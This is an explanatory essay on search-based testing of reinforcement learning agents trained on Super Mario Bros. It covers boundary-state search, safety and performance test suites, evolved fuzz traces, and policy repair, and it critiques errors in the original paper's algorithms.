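# Search-based testing of reinforcement learning agents by Bernhard Aichernig and coauthors

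## The testing problem and the agents that were tested

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Martin Tappler, Filip Cano Córdoba, Bernhard Aichernig and Bettina Könighofer, presents a method for testing programs that have learned to act by trial and error. It appeared in 2022 at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference. The method searches an environment for situations in which failure is near but still avoidable, puts a trained program into them, and counts how often it fails. It also evolves sequences of actions to serve as a benchmark for the program's performance. The authors tried both parts of the method on programs trained to play Super Mario Bros.

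Aichernig is the third of four authors, and Graz University of Technology's record of the paper marks only Tappler as corresponding author, so it is safest to credit the paper's claims to the whole group. Aichernig works in formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of software. His *CV* (2025) lists learning-based testing, which infers a model of a system from its outward behaviour and derives tests from that model, among his current topics. In April 2025 he left Graz for Johannes Kepler University Linz, where he heads the Institute of Formal Models and Verification, according to his announcement *New Position at JKU* (2025).

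### Reinforcement learning, by way of Mario

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. It tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. In Super Mario Bros., the environment is the game. The agent presses buttons to make Mario run or jump, and the game returns the next screen and a reward that depends on how far Mario got and whether he survived. After many thousands of attempts, the agent has a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state.

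The usual mathematical model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Tappler and colleagues define it as a finite set of states *S*, an initial state *s₀*, a finite set of actions *A*, a transition function *P* and a reward function *R*. *P(s, a, s′)* is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s′*. If Mario stands at the edge of a pit and the agent presses jump, *P* gives the probability of each situation he might be in a moment later. *R* assigns a reward to every such step. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, so a policy can be a function from states to actions, with no memory.

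Some states, called terminal states, end the run. The authors divide them into goal states, in which the agent has accomplished its task, and unsafe states, which count as safety violations. In Mario, the agent reaches a goal state by finishing the level and an unsafe state by losing a life. "Safety" in this paper therefore means only that the agent stays out of states that somebody marked as unsafe beforehand. A trace records a run's states, actions and rewards in order. An action trace contains only the actions, which for Mario are button presses that anyone can replay from the start of the level.

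### Two questions about a trained agent

Aichernig and coauthors want to know whether the trained agent avoids safety violations and whether it performs well from a wide variety of states.

It is hard to answer either question from ordinary scores. Aichernig and coauthors note that most evaluations of reinforcement learning compare mean and median scores across tasks. These scores come from runs in which the agent starts from its usual position and follows its learned behavior. An agent that has learned one good route through a level can score well and still be helpless two steps off that route. It may also reach a dangerous jump so rarely, or from such an easy position, that a hundred ordinary runs contain little information about how it handles the jump.

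The obvious remedy is to test the agent in more situations, but a tester cannot simply list the ones that matter. Even an agent with only two possible actions can play forty steps in about a trillion different ways, and the environment is often not fully known. Aichernig and coauthors also treat both the environment and the agent as probabilistic, since a learned policy may have to choose at random between actions that look equally good. The agent may therefore pass a test once and fail it the next time, so they run every test repeatedly and report averages.

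The policy is also hard to test because it is stored in the weights of a neural network. In conventional software, a tester can find the line of code that compares a number with a limit and write a test for it, but a network has no such lines. Judging whether an agent performs well is a further problem, because it requires some idea of the best possible performance, which is unknown for most tasks.

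### Why testing, and not proof

In 2022, verification was a more ambitious alternative to testing. On the page *Group Aichernig*, Aichernig's former group in Graz distinguishes falsification, which looks for defects efficiently, from verification, which aims to show that a system has none. But Tappler and colleagues judged that all existing approaches to verifying trained networks scaled poorly and could not yet handle networks of industrial size.

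That judgement has held up fairly well. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, still describes scale as a bottleneck and finds that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activations. Policies with an internal memory are harder still to verify. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier methods either rest on strong modelling assumptions or run into severe scaling problems. The Mario networks are small and feedforward, with piecewise-linear activations, so size alone might not have prevented their verification. But a proof that Mario never falls into a pit would also need a formal description of how each button press changes what happens next in the game.

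The other alternative is to guard the policy while it runs, which avoids having to verify the whole network. Könighofer, the paper's fourth author, has worked on this for years. Baustädter (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes her "shield", a component that checks each action the learned system proposes before it is carried out and can step in when the action is unsafe. The shield requires a lot of computation. In Baustädter's example, a drone's controller has to account for billions of states even on a small, clearly defined course, and the approach soon reaches its limits in larger worlds. Tappler and colleagues also object that such methods typically need a complete and faithful model of the environment's dynamics, which often doesn't exist.

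Their own framework requires much less. The tester must be able to run the environment, observe its output, and tell whether a run completed the task, completed part of it, or violated safety. The tester doesn't need to know the exact state, so the authors expect the method to work even in environments that are only partly observable. These conditions are easy to meet in a game emulator but may not be in a physical system, because the search has to try actions that lead to failure.

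Testing cannot guarantee that an agent will not fail. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the standard point that empirical validation alone cannot rule out failures that appear only under rare conditions, and this holds however the tests are chosen. Well-chosen tests can make finding a failure more likely, which is the more modest aim of the 2022 paper. That paper noted that testing had received less attention than verification and runtime enforcement. The gap has since narrowed. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) lists a range of rival tools, including MDPFuzz, which uses rewards to decide which test inputs to try again, and STARLA, which uses the agent's internal estimates of each action's value to predict which runs will fail.

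### Three ideas from software testing

The authors did not invent their ingredients. They took them from the testing of conventional programs and adapted them to agents.

The first is backtracking search, which works like exploring a maze by following one corridor as far as it goes and, at a dead end, returning to the last junction to try another way. Computer scientists call this depth-first search, and testers use it to find valid and invalid ways for a program to run. In Mario, the dead ends are deaths. The authors had reason to think a search like this would get through a level because symbolic agents, which work by explicit rules and search, performed best in the Mario AI and NetHack competitions and reached solutions faster than neural agents.

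Boundary value testing is based on the observation that programs tend to fail at the edges of a range. If a form accepts ages from 18 upwards, a sensible tester tries 17, 18 and 19 before 43. An environment like Mario's has no such numerical boundary, so Aichernig and his coauthors instead used the points where the search had to backtrack.

Fuzzing means automatically generating large numbers of unusual inputs, often by making random changes to an input that works, to look for cases the programmer never considered. Testers have used it on operating system kernels, communication protocols and parsers, which the authors give as a reason to expect it to cope with large environments. In the abstract of a 2023 keynote, *Learning-based Testing of Robustness and Time*, Aichernig wrote that traditional testing approaches can be inadequate for catching subtle errors and corner cases, though he was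 discussing complex software such as network protocols and automotive controllers, not game-playing agents.

Put together, these ideas give a procedure in four steps:

1. A depth-first search finds a reference trace, a run that completes the task though not necessarily in the best way, and records the boundary states along it, from which a wrong action can make failure certain.
2. Safety tests replay parts of the reference trace to bring the agent to or near a boundary state, hand over control, and count how often it then reaches an unsafe state.
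3. Fuzzing turns the reference trace into a varied set of further action traces that collect high rewards and visit many different states.
4. Performance tests drop the agent into states along these fuzz traces and compare the reward it collects from there with the reward the fuzz traces themselves collect.

Step 2 assumes a demanding standard of safety: a safe agent should avoid violations in any situation, including those it would never reach on its own. The preprint states this without qualification. The published version presents it as the authors' intuition, which is more careful, since a tester could reasonably hold that an agent need only be safe in the states it visits.

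### The Mario agents

Aichernig and coauthors took the agents' design from *Train a Mario-playing RL Agent*, a public tutorial by Feng, Subramanian and colleagues for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Because the agent is off-the-shelf, nobody can suspect the testers of having designed it to fail, but using it limits what one can infer about stronger agents.

The tutorial's agent is a double deep Q-network. *Q(s, a)* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. A neural network estimates this value for every available action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The network is called "double" because two copies of it compute this target. One copy chooses the best next action,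 and the other, which is updated only occasionally, estimates that action's value. Using separate copies for these steps reduces Q-learning's known tendency to overrate actions whose estimates happen to be too high.

The network's input is pixels from the screen, not the game's internal variables. Each screen of 240 by 256 pixels becomes an 84 by 84 greyscale image, and the network receives four consecutive images stacked together. Several frames are needed because a single frame of Mario in mid-air does not show whether he is rising or falling. Three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers turn this stack into one value per action. The tutorial's version, with two actions, has about 1.7 million adjustable weights, which is very few by the standards of current AI models but still far too many for a person to read.

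By default the game software offers all 256 button combinations of the Nintendo controller, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Tappler and colleagues trained agents with three much smaller action sets, whose names recur throughout their results:

- *2-moves*: run fast to the right, and jump to the right.
- *basic*: the same two, plus running slowly to the right and to the left.
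- *right-complex*: the *basic* set without running left, but with actions for pressing up and down. This is the largest of the three.

Aichernig and coauthors tuned the learning parameters until performance was satisfactory and then fixed them, so the agents differ only in action set, length of training and reward scheme. They tested agents after 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the level. Feng and colleagues recommend at least 40,000. Aichernig and coauthors stopped at 80,000 because they saw little improvement after 40,000. Training took several days on a dedicated cluster. During training, the agent acts at random on every step at first and on one step in ten by the end, so that it encounters states its current policy would miss.

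In the normal reward scheme, the agent receives up to +5 per step for moving right, loses a little for time spent, and receives −25 for dying. The game software's default penalty for dying is smaller, at −15, according to Kauten's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*.

The −25 penalty for dying matters less the further away the death is, because the agent maximises the expected return, the sum of all rewards in an episode, each multiplied by *γᵗ*. Here *t* is the number of steps until the reward arrives and *γ*, the discount factor, is 0.9. The penalty counts for almost its full 25 points if the agent dies on the next step, but only about 3 if it dies in twenty steps, which is less than the reward for a single step of running at full speed now. The agent's only other incentive to survive is the reward it would earn by staying alive, and that is discounted in the same way.

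## Finding boundary states and turning them into safety tests

Aichernig and coauthors find the starting points for their safety tests by searching the game itself, before they test any agent.

### Bad states and boundary states

Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy that starts from it reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. For example, Mario is in a bad state when he has run over the edge of a pit and is falling. The state is not yet unsafe because he has not lost a life, but he can no longer avoid losing one.

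A boundary state is a state *s* that is not bad, but from which some action *a* can lead to a bad state *s′*, meaning *P(s, a, s′)* > 0. For example, Mario is in a boundary state at the last point on the edge from which he can still jump over the pit, because if he keeps running, he can no longer avoid falling in.

A state is "not bad" if only some policy has some chance of avoiding an unsafe state from there. Even if a perfect player would die 99 times in 100, the state is still not bad, and it can count as a boundary state. This can't happen in a deterministic environment, where each policy either leads to death from a given state or doesn't. A state can also be not bad when the player can't finish the level, for example if Mario were stuck behind a wall but could stand there safely forever.

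Both definitions refer to all policies, so they depend on the environment and not on the agent. A tester can therefore find the boundary states once and use them to compare any number of agents. However, these states may not be where a particular agent is weak. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead define the boundary by the tested model's behaviour. They look for pairs of nearly identical driving situations, one where the model keeps the car in its lane and one where it fails. Retraining the model can therefore move the boundary.

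The search of Aichernig and coauthors runs without the agent, and the tests that follow need only the agent's next action, which a deterministic policy can supply as well as a stochastic one. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the rival tool STARLA, wrongly describes the search as part of the agent's execution and wrongly states that the method works only for agents with a stochastic policy.

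### The search

The depth-first search keeps a list of the states it has visited, in order, and a list of the actions that led to them. It also keeps a set called *Explored*, which holds the states it has given up on. In each state it follows the same rules:

1. If the state is unsafe, add it to *Explored* and go back to the previous state.
2. If the state is a goal state, stop. The search has succeeded.
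3. Otherwise try every action in turn, several times each in case the results differ. Whenever an action leads to a state that is not yet on the list of visited states, add the state and the action to the lists and continue from there.
4. If no action has led to the goal, add the state to *Explored* and go back.

To backtrack, the search must be able to restore the environment to an earlier state. A game emulator can do this by loading a saved snapshot or by replaying the same button presses from the start.

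Once the search has reached the goal, the reference trace consists of the visited states that are not in *Explored*, with the actions that led to them. For each state on the reference trace, the algorithm checks whether the state the search visited next is in *Explored*. If it is, the search went the wrong way first and had to come back, so the algorithm reports a boundary state.

Tappler and colleagues illustrate this with a small environment that has two actions, *a* and *b*. Their search visits eleven states:

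| Visited state | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ | s₉ | s₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action that led to it | – | a | a | b | a | b | b | a | a | b | b |
| In *Explored*? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

From s₁, the search first tries *a*, which leads to s₂. It backtracks from s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, then takes *b* from s₁ to s₆ and *a* from s₆ to s₇. At s₇ it tries *a* first, backtracks from s₈ and s₉, and then reaches the goal, s₁₀, with *b*. Removing these six explored states leaves the reference trace s₀, *a*, s₁, *b*, s₆, *a*, s₇, *b*, s₁₀. The algorithm reports s₁ and s₇ as boundary states because the search visited an explored state immediately after each of them.

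This example is a better guide for reimplementing the method than the pseudocode, which contains two mistakes. The pseudocode adds the old state to the list of visited states instead of the new one. It also lacks an instruction to leave the loop after reaching the goal, so the search could keep adding states to the end of the reference trace.

The search goes back one step at a time, so the first escape it finds is the last one available on that path. If it runs Mario into a pit, it tries other actions during the fall, then at the edge, until it reaches the last point from which a jump still works. The boundary tests are therefore hard by construction, and an agent that normally jumps a little earlier may never have practised jumping from that point.

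With two buttons to choose from at each step, a ten-step fall allows 1,024 different sequences, so trying them all could take a long time. The search avoids much of this work by skipping states it has already visited. Tappler and colleagues suggest merging similar states, for example by leaving the elapsed time out of a state's description, so that the search can skip more.

Trying every action repeatedly can take a lot of computation, and the amount is very sensitive to the number of actions, as Zolfagharian and colleagues point out. This was a minor problem in Mario because the search used only the *2-moves* set, running and jumping to the right, which is enough to complete most levels. The search took a few minutes on a standard laptop. In a follow-up, *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) report average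 search times of about 8 seconds to about 2.5 minutes for the first four levels. Computation would be a much bigger problem in an environment where finishing the task requires a larger set of actions.

### How often to repeat an action

If an action can have several results, the search has to repeat it to find them all. Aichernig and coauthors cite *Learning Nondeterministic Mealy Machines* (2014), in which Khalili and Tacchella infer models of systems that may respond differently to the same input.

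Suppose one result has probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent tries all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see it with confidence *c*, the tester needs enough tries to bring this chance down to 1 − *c*, which gives the paper's formula:

*rep(c, p)* = log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment, so more likely outcomes need fewer tries. For *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, the formula gives 21.9, which rounds up to 22 repetitions of every action in every state.

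They write that this number of repetitions ensures the search observes all possible states with a probability of at least *c*. This claim is too strong because the formula covers only one successor at a time. If an action has ten equally likely successors, each has a 90% chance of appearing in 22 tries, but the chance that all ten appear is about 30%. Seeing all ten with 90% confidence takes 44 tries. The probability also falls along a path. If the search can reach a state only through five one-in-ten results in a row, its chance of seeing all five is about 60% with 22 tries at each step.

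A tester can compensate by choosing a higher *c*, but *p*, the smallest transition probability, is harder to know. The method is meant for environments whose dynamics the tester does not know, so the tester has to guess *p*. If the guess is too high, the search may miss a rare escape and give up on a state that was not bad.

### Are the reported states really boundary states?

Tappler and colleagues state that every boundary state reported by the search meets the formal definition. This holds under three conditions: the search encounters every possible result of every action, every run ends in either a goal state or an unsafe state, and no sequence of actions leads back to an earlier state. When the search abandons a state under these conditions, no path from that state leads to the goal. Every run from there must then end in an unsafe state, so the state is bad.

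With cycles, the argument breaks down. Take an environment with five states:

- From the start, the only way leads to *x*.
- From *x*, one action leads to *y* and the other to the goal.
- From *y*, one action leads to an unsafe state and the other back to *x*.

Suppose the search tries *y* first. From *y* it reaches the unsafe state and backtracks to *y*. The other action leads to *x*, which the search has already visited, so it skips that action. No actions remain at *y*, so the search adds *y* to *Explored*, returns to *x* and reaches the goal. The algorithm reports *x* as a boundary state.

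But *y* is not bad, since an agent in *y* can return to *x* and go from there to the goal. No action in *x* leads to a bad state, so *x* is not a boundary state. The algorithm omits the true boundary state, *y*, where one of the two actions is fatal. It can even report a boundary state where there is no danger. If both actions in *y* led back to *x*, the search would still backtrack from *y* and report *x*.

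These errors were found by tracing the printed algorithm by hand, not by experiment, and they probably matter little in the Mario study. There, the search can only move right, so Mario rarely returns to an earlier position and most cycles are avoided. But if he jumps against a pipe and falls back to the same spot, only the time on the clock may have changed. Leaving time out of the state, as the authors suggest doing to speed up the search, would turn this into a cycle.

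Cycles are much more common in the gridworlds of the 2024 paper, where the agent moves around a floor plan and can turn left or right on the spot, so four left turns return it to the state it started from. In that paper, Tappler and colleagues define a boundary state more simply, as a state on the reference trace to which the search backtracked. Under this definition, any such state the algorithm finds is a boundary state, but a boundary state no longer needs to have a fatal action.

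Even without cycles, the choice of actions can affect which boundary states the search reports. Suppose Mario is running towards a pit and is already too close to jump. Neither of the two actions used in the search can save him. An agent with the *basic* action set can also run left, which might stop him in time. The search may therefore report a boundary state that is not one for the *basic* agent, because that agent can still avoid the pit after the action that the search treats as fatal.

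Agents can still pass the simple tests, because the search reached the goal from every state it reports, and all three kinds of Mario agent have the two actions it used. At worst, some tests start in situations less dangerous than the definition suggests.

### Boundary states the search misses

The search can also miss true boundary states, which is probably the greater weakness. In the eleven-state example, it reached the goal after trying *a* in s₆, so it never tried *b* there. If *b* is fatal, s₆ is a boundary state that the algorithm does not report. Similarly, at a pit in Mario, a search that tries jumping before running may clear the pit at once and record no boundary state. The test suite therefore depends partly on the order in which the actions are listed.

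The method also uses only one reference trace, and all the reported boundary states lie on it. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that a single trace may be difficult to find and may not lead to all safety-critical situations. They are right about coverage, since Tappler and colleagues themselves show, in their 2024 paper, a gridworld with safety-critical squares that are not in the test suite. A tester could repeat the search with the actions in a different order each time, which would give more traces and boundary states but wouldn't guarantee finding them all. Zolfagharian and colleagues overstate the problem, though, when they claim that the method requires the trace's boundary states to lead to all unsafe states. It works with whatever boundary states the search finds.

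### Three safety test suites

From the reference trace and its boundary states, Aichernig and coauthors build three kinds of test suite, each a set of action traces.

The simple boundary test suite contains one test for each boundary state. If the state lies at depth *d*, meaning that the reference trace reaches it after *d* actions, the test consists of those *d* actions. In the 2024 experiments, Tappler and colleagues derived 31 test cases for Mario's third level, which is relatively short but has many pits, and 16 for the fourth. The number of test cases therefore also gives a rough idea of how dangerous a level is.

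The interval test suite, *IT(is)*, adds tests that hand over control slightly earlier or later. Its tests replay the first *d* + *off* actions, where the offset *off* takes every whole number from −*is* to *is*. With an interval size of 1, the tests hand over control one step before the boundary state, at the boundary state and one step after it.

In the earlier example of an age limit, a tester tries values on both sides of the boundary because the program should handle both correctly. For an agent, the far side of the boundary is a bad state, where every policy fails. A test starting there would always fail, whatever the agent has learned, so the interval tests start only from states on the reference trace. If a test starts one step after the boundary state, the right move has already been made and the agent only has to continue from there. If it starts one step before, the agent has a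 little more time.

The action-coverage test suite, *AC(k)*, uses an idea from combinatorial testing, which looks for faults that appear only when certain inputs occur together. Each test follows the reference trace until *k* steps before the boundary state, plays a sequence of *k* actions, and then lets the agent take over. The suite has one test for every possible sequence, so it shows which combinations of actions near a boundary state lead to trouble.

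| Suite | Tests per boundary state | With two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 1 |
| Interval, *IT(is)* | 2·*is* + 1 | 3 for *is* = 1 |
| Action coverage, *AC(k)* | \|*A*\|ᵏ, where \|*A*\| is the number of actions | 4 for *k* = 2 |

The action-coverage suite grows quickly. With ten actions and *k* = 2, it would need 100 tests per boundary state. Because of this growth, the *AC(2)* tests of the *right-complex* agent, which has the largest action set, did not finish on the second Mario level before the paper's submission deadline.

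Unlike the interval tests, the action-coverage tests can leave the reference trace. If the reference trace runs up to the edge of a pit, one of the other sequences may make Mario jump too early and fall into it. The agent then takes over in a state where it will fail whatever it does.

### Running a test

To run a test, the tester first replays the action trace. The agent then chooses the next *l* actions, where *l* is the test length. It can take over from there because its policy needs only the current state. If the agent reaches an unsafe state within these *l* steps, the test fails. Otherwise the test passes, even if the agent has not finished the level.

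A test is invalid if the replay consistently reaches a terminal state, because the agent then has nothing left to do. This rule removes action-coverage tests that kill Mario before the agent takes over, but not tests in which the agent takes over while he is falling into a pit, since he is still alive.

In the 2022 experiments, the authors ran each 40-step test ten times and recorded the share of runs that failed.

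Aichernig and coauthors recommend a test length *l* considerably greater than the shortest path to the next unsafe state, since a shorter test could end before a mistake takes effect. But if the test is too long, the agent may pass the first danger and die at the next one, and the tester would then count the failure against the wrong boundary state. In the 2024 paper, Tappler and colleagues therefore chose lengths so that each test ended before the next boundary state, which made the tests independent of each other.

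They also made the agent take a random action instead of its own choice with a probability of 1% at each step of a test. In a test of 40 steps, about one run in three would contain at least one random action. These actions take the agent into states that its own policy would avoid, including some of the dangerous gridworld squares missing from the test suite. They will sometimes make an agent fall into the lava if it walks along the edge instead of keeping enough distance that it can survive an occasional wrong move.

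## Evolved action sequences as a performance benchmark and as repair data

The safety tests check only whether an agent survives for a few dozen steps. To judge how well it plays, Tappler and colleagues compare its reward with that of fuzz traces, which are action sequences they evolve from the reference trace. They use fuzz traces because the best possible reward is usually unknown. In their 2024 follow-up, they also used fuzz traces to train agents and to repair agents that had failed safety tests.

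### How the traces evolve

The authors use a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with a single action trace, the button presses of the reference trace. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. Choose parents from the previous generation at random, favouring those with a high score, called fitness.
2. Produce 50 new traces. On average, a quarter come from crossover, which combines two parents, and the rest from mutation, which alters one.
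3. Play each new trace from the start of the level and calculate its fitness.
4. Save a copy of the fittest trace.

After 50 generations, the algorithm has tried 2,500 traces and saved 50. These 50 are the fuzz traces.

Crossover cuts two parents at the same randomly chosen step and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. Mutation picks a random length between 1 and 15, then inserts, removes or changes that many actions at a random point, or appends them to the end. After each alteration, there is a 20% chance that mutation stops; otherwise it makes another. A mutated trace goes through five alterations on average, which together affect about 40 actions, a large number for a level that takes roughly 300.

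These alterations are risky because the emulator replays the button presses regardless of where Mario is. If a mutation removes eight steps of running near the start, every later jump comes eight steps too early. Many of the new traces probably end in a pit, so the fitness score has to be higher for the ones that still work.

### The fitness formula

The fitness of an action trace *τ* is a weighted sum:

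*F(τ)* = *λ*cov · *fc(τ)* + *λ*pos · *r*pos*(τ)* + *λ*neg · (1 − |*r*neg*(τ)*|)

The coverage term, *fc*, measures how many new states the trace visits. The term *r*pos is the positive reward the trace collects, which in Mario comes from moving right, and *r*neg is the negative reward, which often reflects the time taken. The algorithm divides each term by its largest value in the current generation, so all three lie between 0 and 1. Tappler and colleagues set the weights to 2, 1.5 and 1, in that order, to emphasise exploration.

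Suppose one trace finds no new states, collects the highest positive reward of its generation, and has a negative reward that is 60% of the largest. Its fitness is 0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. Another trace finds half as many new states as the trace that found the most, collects 80% of the highest positive reward, and has the same negative reward as the first. Its fitness is 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6, so it is more likely to become a parent.

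The preprint's formula for the coverage term contains a mistake. Let *Cov(τ)* be the set of states that the trace visits, and *Cov*ppop the set that all earlier generations visited. The formula counts the states in *Cov*ppop that are not in *Cov(τ)*, which are old states that the trace misses. A trace that kills Mario at the first enemy would miss nearly all of them and get an excellent coverage score. But Tappler and colleagues describe the term in the published version, as in the preprint, as the number of newly visited states. The intended formula must therefore be:

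*fc(τ)* = |*Cov(τ)* \ *Cov*ppop| / max |*Cov(τ′)* \ *Cov*ppop|

Here the backslash means "without", and the maximum is over all traces *τ′* in the current generation.

This definition also explains why the algorithm saves one trace per generation instead of the 50 fittest overall, which might be near-copies of each other. A trace gets no credit for states that an earlier generation has already visited, so repeating an earlier winner's route earns no coverage points.

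However, the formula doesn't require a trace to finish the level, so one that reaches many new states but ends in death halfway through can score higher than one that reaches the flag by a familiar route.

### Testing performance from many starting points

The simple performance test starts every run at the beginning of the level and compares the agent's average total reward with that of the fuzz traces. The more informative version, which the authors call robust performance testing, hands control to the agent partway through:

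1. Pick a fuzz trace at random and play its first 20 actions.
2. From the state this reaches, let the trace play its remaining actions, and separately let the agent play until the run ends. Do each ten times and average the total rewards.
3. Repeat this for ten randomly picked traces and average the results.
4. Lengthen the opening by 20 actions and start again, until fewer than ten traces are long enough.

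Two curves, one for the agent and one for the traces, show the average reward for each length of opening. Both totals include the reward from the shared opening, so the gap between the curves depends only on what happens after the agent takes over. Little reward is left to win or lose near the end of the level, so the curves will tend to meet there even if the agent plays badly.

If a fuzz trace collects more reward than the agent from the same state, the agent could have played better, unless the difference is due to chance. An agent that outperforms the trace may still be far from optimal, because the algorithm selected traces more for exploration than for reward and started from a run that was not necessarily good. The traces would be an even weaker benchmark in a highly random environment, since a fixed list of actions can't react to unexpected events.

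The test adds up rewards without discounting them, but the agents were trained to maximise rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. An agent could therefore maximise its training objective and still score lower than a fuzz trace that gives up a few points now for a safer route later. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the point of the game is to get through the level, but the training objective may be as much at fault as the learning.

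### How the Mario agents performed

Tappler and colleagues evolved separate fuzz traces for each action set, so that each agent was compared only with traces made of moves it could make. This took a few hours on a standard laptop.

On the first level, none of the agents trained for 20,000 episodes came close to the fuzz traces. After 80,000 episodes, the *2-moves* agent, which can only run and jump to the right, was the only one to beat them, and it did so when it took over early in the level. The *basic* agent, which can also run left and walk slowly, barely improved with the additional training.

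Aichernig and coauthors conclude that a larger set of actions may make an agent less robust. They explain the *basic* agent's poor performance by noting that an agent that can move left can return to earlier positions, which gives it many more states to learn about. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the action sets differ in several ways at once. The paper also reports no repeated training runs with the same settings, so part of the difference between agents could be luck.

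The results on the second level (1-2) give further reason for doubt. The *basic* agent did about as well as the others. No agent matched the fuzz traces until very late in the level, when the replayed opening had already taken Mario past several of the dangerous places. The *2-moves* agent also did worse after 80,000 episodes of training than after 40,000.

Aichernig and coauthors also trained agents for the first level with sparser rewards, hoping that the penalty for dying would weigh more heavily. These agents received 10 points for completing each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy, and still lost 25 for dying. To make the results comparable, the researchers tested them with the normal rewards. After both 20,000 and 40,000 episodes, the agents scored well below the fuzz traces unless the opening was longer than 280 actions. The additional training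 made little difference, so the researchers did not continue to 80,000.

The discount factor may partly explain this. If a segment takes about 60 steps, the 10 points for completing it are worth only about 0.02 points to an agent when it starts the segment, so the agent would have almost no incentive to keep moving forward for most of it.

### A trained challenger as the benchmark

Another way to get a benchmark is to train a second agent, as *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does with a tool called Delta. Delta first runs a safety-testing program, CureFuzz, on the agent under test and records everything that agent does. It then trains a "challenger" on these records by offline reinforcement learning, which requires no further interaction with the environment. Finally, Delta starts both agents from the same conditions, varies those conditions to look for weaknesses,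 and reports an "optimality bug" whenever the challenger collects more reward.

The experiments tested Delta on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and making two simulated robots hop and walk. Of the three offline learning methods compared, BCQ, which keeps the challenger close to actions that appear in the records, found the most bugs. The table gives its averages for two-hour searches. The number of distinct bugs is the number of cells in a grid of possible starting conditions that contained at least one bug.

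| Task | Agent's mean reward | Challenger's mean reward | Bugs | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 105.6 | 81.0 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752.0 | 58.2 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450.0 | 467.4 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,738.8 | 1,648.8 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 |

Delta found an average of about 2,518 bugs per task. Averaged over the five tasks, it found 50.2% more bugs than the best competing search method, but the competing methods were designed to find safety failures and needed Delta's challenger for this comparison.

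In Acrobot, the challenger did slightly worse than the agent on average but still beat it from thousands of starting positions, which shows that a challenger doesn't have to be the better player overall. The raw bug counts call for some caution because any advantage counts as a bug, however small. In MountainCar, where the agent loses one point per step, reaching the hilltop one step sooner is enough. The 3,752 MountainCar bugs also fell into only 58 grid cells, and when He and colleagues grouped the agent's runs by similarity, they found only three or four patterns of behaviour.

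A challenger can react to what happens and start from any position, while a fuzz trace works only from the states along its own route. But Delta has to train a new challenger for every agent it tests, and the challenger learns only from that agent's behaviour. Fuzz traces come from the environment, so a tester can reuse them for any agent with the same actions. He and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

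Aichernig and coauthors argue that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the agent is already close to optimal. This claim is too strong. If the agent never tried a good route, the route may be missing from the records too, and the challenger would have little chance of learning it. They acknowledge that an undertrained challenger can miss real weaknesses, and they describe their bug counts as a lower bound.

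### Training agents on fuzz traces

Fuzz traces contain examples of good play, so an agent can also learn from them. In the 2024 paper, Tappler and colleagues trained an agent on these traces using deep Q-learning from demonstrations. The algorithm first trains the network on the demonstrations alone, with an extra term in the training objective that raises the value of the demonstrated action above the alternatives. The agent then practises in the environment as usual, but half of each training batch still comes from the demonstrations.

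To collect demonstrations, Aichernig and coauthors doubled the population to 100 traces per generation and kept every trace that completed the level, instead of only the fittest. To keep the comparison fair, they counted the 5,000 fuzzing runs as part of the training budget, so agents with demonstrations trained for 15,000 episodes and ordinary agents for 20,000.

The automatic demonstrations made little difference on Mario's first and fourth levels. On the second and third, which require more precise jumps, agents with demonstrations learned to play well while ordinary agents hardly progressed. One of the authors also played and recorded 50 successful runs of each level. Agents trained on these recordings did slightly better on three levels and learned faster on the third level, but their results were less stable. The automatic demonstrations were therefore nearly as useful as human ones,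 and no one had to play the game to produce them.

### Repairing a policy

Suppose an agent has finished training and then fails some of its safety tests. Tappler and colleagues repair it as follows:

1. List the states at which the agent failed. These are the repair states.
2. Search the fuzz traces for steps taken near any repair state. In Mario, "near" means within the horizontal distance that he typically covers during one test. If there are too few examples, search the environment for more.
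3. Let the faulty agent play, and store its runs as ordinary experience.
4. Retrain the network on a mixture of both, raising the share of fuzz-trace examples gradually from zero to one half.
5. Let the agent practise in the environment for another 5,000 episodes while it continues to learn from the mixture.
6. Test it again. If it still fails, add the new repair states to the list and repeat.

The gradual mixing in step 4 is meant to correct the agent's behaviour near the failures without making it forget how to play the rest of the level.

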